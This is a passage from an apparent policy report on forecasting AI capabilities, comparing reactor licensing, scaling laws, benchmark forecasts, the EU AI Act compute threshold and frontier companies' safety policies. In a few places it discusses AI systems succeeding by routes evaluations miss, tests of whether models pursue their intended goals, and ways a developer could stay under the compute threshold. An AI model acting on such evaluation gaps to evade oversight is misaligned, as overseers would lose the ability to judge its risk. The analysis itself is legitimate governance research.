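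In July 2004 the advisory committee (ACRS) found reasonable assurance that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Westinghouse Electric Company Application* (2004) explains that the committee concentrated on what had changed since the AP600 and concluded that most of its earlier findings still applied. This saved a great deal of work, but any mistake in the AP600 review could have carried over to the AP1000.

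### Testing the first plants

The first AP1000s to start up were Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 in China. Their operators tested the cooling systems at high temperature in 2016 and 2017, before loading fuel, and started the reactors in 2018. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), in which nuclear regulators share their reviews of new designs, describes the results in its *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021).

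Because all AP1000s share a standard design, the plan called for some tests on only the first plant and others on only the first three. On the first plant, engineers measured vibration inside the reactor vessel, the warming of the large water tank, and natural circulation through the emergency heat exchanger. On the first three, they were to check that the cold-water tanks switched from circulating water to draining, and to release steam through the first three valve stages.

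At Sanmen 1, some valves did not work as expected during the steam release, and the designer modified them. Pipes in a safety-related system vibrated at both plants. The designer changed that part of the system, but the vibration was still a problem when Sanmen 1 started up, and workers had to tighten the fasteners again. Some shielding and insulation also performed poorly.

These were mostly equipment faults, which a program that models the valves as working would not have predicted. MDEP's report is good evidence that the passive systems worked once engineers had fixed the faults. But it provides little evidence of how accurate the accident programs were, because it does not compare their predictions with the measured flows and temperatures.

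The owners of Vogtle 3 and 4 asked to skip some of the tests because the Chinese plants had already done them. The NRC agreed to drop three tests in January 2019 and approved further requests later. The owners had to show that the Chinese results were representative of their own reactors. Skipping a test also spared the equipment some severe changes in temperature and pressure. The Chinese results are convincing evidence about the physics of a standard design but much weaker evidence about construction faults at Vogtle, which is one reason each Vogtle unit still had to pass its own acceptance checks.

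None of the special tests that MDEP lists involved a pipe break or the opening of the fourth-stage valves on a hot reactor, which would release steam and water from the reactor directly into the containment building. Engineers have therefore not tested at full size whether the large tank would drain into a reactor that had just lost its pressure, or whether water collecting in the containment building would keep cooling the core afterwards. The building's response in the first moments after a large break is also a prediction. The NRC found that Westinghouse's large containment rig gave valid data only for steady conditions, so the company had to use pessimistic inputs to calculate that response.

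## AI capability forecasts: what has been predicted before training, and how well

Westinghouse could use the laws of physics to judge which results from a small test rig would hold in a full-size reactor. AI developers have no comparable theory behind their scaling laws, but OpenAI still predicted GPT-4's pretraining loss accurately from much smaller models. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do have been less reliable.

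### From small training runs to a test score

To measure loss, a developer gives a model text it has not seen and checks the probability the model assigned to each successive fragment, or token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 50 per cent after the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 10 per cent, the loss is 2.30. The developer averages the losses over the whole text.

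The small models behind a scaling law should be trained by the method the developer plans to use for the large one. The simple power law usually needs one more term:

L = c + a × C^(−b)

Here c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because some parts of a text are unpredictable from what came before.

Suppose a developer trains four models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and measures losses of 1.40, 1.24, 1.10 and 1.00. If C counts computation in multiples of the smallest run, a curve with c = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 fits these results. For a model with a thousand times the computation of the largest of the four, the predicted loss is

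0.6 + 0.8 × 1,000,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.80

But a curve without the extra term, L = 1.4 × C^(−0.0486), stays within 1.5 per cent of the first across all four small models and gives 0.72 for the large model. Repeated training runs also differ slightly, so the developer could easily mistake one curve for the other. Other errors come from changes in the method, such as when the developer runs short of good data or when settings that suit a small model work badly for a large one.

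The next step is to convert loss into a test score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent. Scores typically stay near that level while loss is high, rise steeply over a narrow range and then level off. One such curve is

score = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^(20 × (L − 0.8)))

The large model would score 62.5 per cent with a loss of 0.80 and about 87 per cent with a loss of 0.72. Forecasts that differ modestly on loss can therefore differ widely on ability.

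The developer could also learn little about this second curve from the small models. The best of them, with a loss of 1.00, would score 26 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than a percentage point, so the developer could not tell that model from one that was guessing. It would have to take the curve from larger existing models, which may have been trained differently.

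Even a correctly predicted score does not show what people could do with the model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions behind forecasts of dangerous abilities. One is that a model that fails the test would also fail the real task. They think a developer might justify this assumption for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might succeed by a route the test does not cover.

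### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. To predict GPT-4's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code, researchers fitted the formula with the extra term to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

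The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the checks. The researchers assumed that

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

and estimated α and k from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They registered the forecast before training finished, using only information they had before it started.

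The formula fails for a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. Its report plots the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

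This prediction succeeded over a longer extrapolation than most engineers would attempt. But the 15 missing problems, though few, are an important limitation, because a regulator worried about a new model mostly wants to know whether it will do things that earlier models could not do at all, and the method cannot predict that.

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about someone who took a bet and must judge whether the bet was a good decision. In the difficult cases, a bad bet wins or a good one loses. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly, although extrapolating the earlier trend would have given a poor score.

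OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used or the details of its training data, so outsiders could not repeat either forecast. That same year its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of predicting a new model's abilities that "it's like a fun guessing game for us" (quoted by Barnett and Thiergart). His remark is consistent with the report, because the two forecasts covered loss and short programming problems, which are a small part of what a model can do.

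### Tests on models that already existed

Most of the evidence on task forecasts comes from backtests, in which researchers fit a curve to small models' results and compare it with results already available for larger models. Backtests are inexpensive and useful, but they are easier to pass than registered forecasts because researchers can try several curves and choose which tasks to include after seeing how the large models did.

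Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a series of small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1 per cent of the computation used for the larger ones. The researchers predicted a loss on the correct answers from model size and amount of data, then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four other tests, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on the harder-to-predict tests also tended to vary more between saved versions of the same model.

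Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because of how they are calculated. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests. They found that performance correlated less with computation at each step from the model's raw probabilities to its final score. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent is marked right if each of the three wrong answers gets 20 per cent, but wrong if one of them gets 45 per cent. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which change less regularly as models grow.

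*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a conclusion about which training data was better.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Bhagia and colleagues used closely related models and familiar tests, but still had trouble predicting scores on half of the tests. A developer in the same position can probably forecast some scores to within a few points, but can't easily tell in advance whether a new test, perhaps one written to detect a dangerous skill, will be among the minority that are predictable.

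### Forecasts published before the results

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a forecast that readers could later check. They first compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The method they chose uses a model's release date to predict its rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and then uses that rating to predict its test score.

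One of their forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They expected that by the start of 2026 AI agents would solve 54 per cent with a simple set-up and 87 per cent with the best available one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6 points below the higher forecast. With a minimal set-up the same model solved about 74 per cent, about 20 points above the lower forecast. These comparisons are rough because the set-ups do not match exactly. The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored recent gains from using more computation per answer.

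METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the longest tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR predicted that time horizons would double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares that prediction with four later models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached the predicted time horizons one to three months early. At that rate of doubling, that means their time horizons were about 10 to 35 per cent longer than METR's trend implied for their release dates.

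That is good accuracy for such a simple method, though the comparison ends in November 2025. The measurements are less certain. METR treats the time people need for each task as known, although few people attempted some tasks and nobody finished others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the times for people were off by as much as individuals differ from one another, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured time horizon of ten hours might then have a true one anywhere from about four to 23 hours. The trend is therefore more reliable for estimating how fast AI is improving than for judging whether a particular model will pass a fixed limit.

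Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no track record of accurate forecasts existed, and pointed out that developers may not have many generations of models on which to build one before the models become dangerous. A short track record now exists, for a few tests and over a year or less.

### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

By early 2025 many observers thought that pretraining was running out of room to improve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described reports that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Companies were getting more from models that reason at length before answering. Caputo wrote only that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and for a while OpenAI's figures were consistent with that.

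The company published those figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their progress by loss and use it in shared safety standards. His chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

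A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40 per cent. A loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent. The difference looks small, and would not lead anyone to expect new mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

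Loss also departed from its earlier trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

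Someone who extended the old line in February would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 over the next nine months. On the new line it fell by nearly 0.12, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The break does not show that OpenAI's own scaling laws failed, because the chart plots loss against date rather than training computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. OpenAI may have predicted each new model's loss correctly from small runs that used its new methods. The break is a much bigger problem for outsiders, who have only the dates and published results to forecast from, and for anyone forecasting several models ahead.

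Better methods and data make an old scaling curve obsolete because each unit of computation achieves more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated this effect by training small models on each combination of public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. They compared test scores because the losses of models trained on different data are hard to compare. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as 12 times as much computation, and better model designs and training methods had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a forecaster using the 2019 curve would have to count each unit of computation in 2025 as about 44 units. The estimate applies to small models, and the factor could be different for large ones.

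Explanations of the 2026 break imply different forecasts. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up. In this view, the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computation already available. The fast fall in loss would then end when the backlog ran out. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, as others believe, the fall could continue or speed up. Too few models have been released since February to decide between these explanations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a similar curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR's view is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

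Some of the break could be an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how it divides text into tokens. If the same text becomes fewer, longer tokens, the average loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. That would make progress between GPT-4 and its immediate successors look slower than it was.

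Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly eases this concern. It measured the loss of open-weight models (those anyone can download) on web pages, code and miscellaneous text published after the models' training data ended, and the three measures agreed closely.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the new rate, and more than three years at the old one. His wording is too vague to score. An aircraft seat manufacturer has to agree with the FAA on what counts as a match before it runs its simulation, and a forecast about AI needs the same kind of definition.

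### Gains after pretraining

A forecaster can predict loss perfectly and still be badly wrong about the finished model. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures from Kaplan's post, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on an index combining many tests.

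| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

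Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, by predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about half as fast. Ivanov fitted this relationship after the scores were known and warns that it may not hold for the leading companies' closed models.

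Developers and users can improve a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it a search engine, a place to run its own code, or software that breaks a long job into steps and checks each one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as the extra training computation that would have produced them. Most of the techniques they examined were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Those that needed extra training typically used less than 1 per cent of the computation in the original run.

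More computation at the time of use has a similar effect. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance in 500. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a person or a test has to recognise the right answer, but the gains can still be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let one model make up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems, using automatic tests to identify working solutions. The share of problems solved rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250.

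Teams of agents extend this further, because they can divide a large task as well as repeat a small one. A forecast that is accurate for a single model working alone could therefore be wrong about what an organisation can do with thousands of copies. For the same reason, a forecast of a score means little unless it states how many attempts, which tools and how much computation it assumes.

OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index or of METR's own index. A forecast that assumed capability would speed up along with the fall in loss would therefore have been wrong on these measures. In December 2026, METR researchers suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer or chain of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss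 barely moves, as it did with o1 and o3, and slower progress in it could hide the benefit of a lower loss.

### Ways to improve the forecasts

One remedy is to forecast an aggregate score instead of a single test, so that the oddities of individual tests partly cancel out. The indices that stayed on trend in 2026 are some evidence that this helps. But aggregate scores have also departed from trend. Three of Epoch AI's four aggregate measures showed an acceleration that it linked to reasoning models.

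These breaks also came at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone forecasting Anthropic's models from the industry trend could have expected the change about a year too early. An aggregate score is also a poor guide to particular skills, because two models with the same score may differ widely in biology or in finding security flaws, and a regulator may care about only one of those.

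*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to forecast performance on tasks where small models score no better than chance. The researchers gave small models extra training on the task they wanted to forecast. The more task data the models received, the smaller the size at which they began to succeed. The researchers used this pattern to estimate when an ordinary model would begin to succeed without the extra training. On four standard tests, they could in some cases predict this for models with up to four times as much computation. The GPT-4 forecast covered a thousandfold increase, but OpenAI had to leave out tasks of this kind.

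Developers can also revise a forecast during training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a reinforcement learning run and used it to predict the model's score at 100,000 hours. The result followed the curve closely. They measured progress on questions of the same kind as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for other skills. It suggests that developers can forecast the results of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't cover, once part of the run is complete.

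For dangerous abilities, developers usually look for warning signs instead of predicting a score. They identify an easier skill that should appear first, test for it repeatedly, and stop or add precautions when a model shows it. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show that the easier skill must come first, or that the gap in training computation between the two skills is large enough. If a developer tests its model each time the training computation has grown fourfold, and the dangerous skill appears at twice the computation of the warning sign, both could emerge between one test and the next. More frequent tests would help, but the developer would also have to forecast the size of the gap to know how often to test.

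## AI rules that already act on forecasts

The European Union's AI Act acts on a forecast of how much computation a developer will use to train a model, which avoids most of the difficulty of forecasting what the model will be able to do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations can match the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

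### The EU's estimate of training computation

Article 52 of the Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model passes the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this duty can begin before training. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training computation before they start the main pretraining run. They have to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep track of actual and expected computation and notify it if the total is going to pass the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding, and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

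One way to make the estimate is to multiply four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each can do per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Suppose a developer plans to run 5,000 chips for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that. The total is

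5,000 × 4,320,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁴

A second method estimates computation from the size of the model and its training text instead of from the chips. For many language models, training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the first figure.

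Both figures are below the threshold, but they cover only pretraining. The Commission also wants developers to count later training and the computation they use to generate private training data, including data they discard. If that adds 20 per cent, the total becomes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the developer has to notify. Pretraining alone would also pass the threshold if the chips ran at 47 per cent of their peak instead of the planned 40.

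The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30 per cent. If the estimate is 8.5 × 10²⁴, the true figure could then be anywhere from about 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developer would not have to notify yet, because it compares the estimate itself, not the upper end of that range, with the 10²⁵ threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ likewise requires no notification, even though the true figure could exceed the threshold. The Commission does not say how confident the developer must be that the error is under 30 per cent, but it expects a record of the method, assumptions and uncertainties.

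That standard is loose but suits its purpose. The developer decides how many chips to use and for how long, and it can measure the computation as training proceeds, so it will discover a bad estimate within weeks. The main consequence of an error is a late notification.

The larger weakness is that computation, which the Commission calls "an imperfect proxy", is only a rough guide to ability. The guidelines do not count computation used for experiments that taught the researchers something but did not feed directly into the model. In distillation, where a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, they also leave out the computation used to train the parent. A distilled model could therefore stay well under the 10²⁵ threshold and still be very capable. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would have to find out about the model's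 abilities some other way.

### Where the EU accepts capability forecasts

A developer can use capability forecasts to contest the presumption. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model will not match the most advanced ones despite passing the threshold. The Commission asks for the model's actual or expected capabilities, including "forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". A company could in principle avoid the extra duties on the basis of predicted test scores.

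The Commission has limited the damage a bad forecast could do here. The developer has to prove its case for an exemption, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission grants the exemption and the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Planned safeguards don't count as a reason for exemption, because they don't change what the model can do.

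The forecast has to be more accurate when the model is close to the leaders. If the best models score 90 per cent on a relevant test and the developer predicts 50, an error of 7 points, typical of the harder tests in the previous section, would not matter. It would matter if the developer predicted 85, because the true score could then be above 90. The developer also has a reason to predict a low score. The guidelines set a tolerance of 30 per cent for computation but do not set one for these forecasts.

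The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a different kind of forecast. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers, usually by capability, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The estimated dates help a company and the Commission prepare, but reaching one does not by itself require the company to stop training.

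### Anthropic's checkpoints

AI companies have also written forecasts into their own safety policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements made after training.

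The policy also called for a safety buffer. Anthropic's tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. If a model is just too weak to set off the warning, the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. That test should give the warning, and effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, before the model reached the dangerous capability.

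The calculation is valid only if someone can predict that the gap is sixfold. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy changelog that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on past observations and rough estimates. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

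The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold checkpoint and dropped the sixfold buffer. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Testers were also to make informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round. This replaced a numerical commitment that Anthropic could not verify with one based on judgement, which was easier to meet but harder for outsiders to check.

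Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It now organises its reviews around regular risk reports covering all its deployed models, instead of fixed multiples of effective compute. It also removed effective compute from one of the most important thresholds, which in March 2025 had been AI that could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The new threshold was AI that would compress two years of progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in overall capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity.

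METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first risk report. It agreed that the risk from the models covered was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

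### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

The new threshold led to the clearest case so far of a company acting on a forecast about models it had not yet released. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and described the threshold in its filings for investors. In early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it reported in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold.

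*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the basis for the decision. For the policy to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, relative to both the pace it would expect without major contributions from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without them. AI, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's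 research.

It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In the first version of its filing, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise an acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

METR had just completed its own assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models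 gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so even the best available measurement could not show whether Anthropic had already passed it, and experts disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra,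 who read the later evidence as showing that it had.

The evidence for Anthropic's own forecast is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would perform. In its filing, Anthropic also doesn't say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's evaluators saw forecasts for a future model, but the public cannot check Anthropic's reasoning now and will find it difficult to score its forecast later.

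The secrecy matters less than it might for this decision. Anthropic was declaring that it had met a threshold that brings more duties and scrutiny, so it had little reason to exaggerate. It is also legally responsible to investors for the accuracy of the document in which it made the statement. A forecast that the threshold was still far away would deserve much more suspicion, and the same redactions would make it just as hard to check.

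Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy, now in version 3.4, a voluntary framework. The company's plans for this stage include recording all critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are pursuing their intended goals. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November the company was still working out what its decision implied.

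### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety policy has moved away from forecasts. The December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. It also required precautions if a model reached certain levels of risk or if OpenAI forecast that it would. The April 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployment. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development.

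One sign of Critical capability in that version is that OpenAI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling for its threshold to be met, so a company following OpenAI's criterion could act much later. OpenAI's second, earlier sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, but this is also a capability that the model must already have.

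OpenAI has still used forecasts in practice. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, and it began preparing safeguards before it had shown that any model had reached that level. This forecast is easy to act on because preparing too early takes some money and effort but does not delay a release.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version relies on early-warning tests instead. The company sets each test's alert level so that the alert should come before a model reaches the dangerous capability, even allowing for progress until the next test. For models that might be exceptionally capable, Google DeepMind also intends to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities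 before and during training "where appropriate". It does not specify a method or how likely a dangerous capability must be before it changes its plans.

All three companies began with fixed multiples of effective compute and later dropped them, probably for overlapping reasons. Effective compute was a poor measure of the capability gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and Anthropic had found that it could not predict the gap its checkpoints depended on.

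### American laws and bills

American law requires less of developers before training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers a company that has started to train a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Planned computation can therefore bring a company under the law during training, but most of the duties come later. The company has to publish a report on the model by the time of release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't require the framework to include a trigger based on a forecast, but a company that includes one has to follow it.

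New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, and it also focuses on disclosure and finished models. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger controls, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would have a finished model to test, so the approval would be more like a reactor's operating licence than its construction permit. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have the government evaluate models and allow it to block dangerous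 ones, so it too would act mainly before release. It would not set binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could apply earlier in a model's development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to limit how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit before training, officials would have to predict how much a planned model would improve on the last one. They could instead test the model repeatedly during training and halt the run if it was improving too quickly, which would require forecasting only a much shorter period.

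### Abaluck's proposal to make forecasts the trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving forecasts far more legal force. Abaluck, an economist, argues that rules tied to capabilities a model has already shown may act too late, because tests can miss important capabilities. He wants a government agency or its contractor to run a set of AI forecasting systems with read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes.

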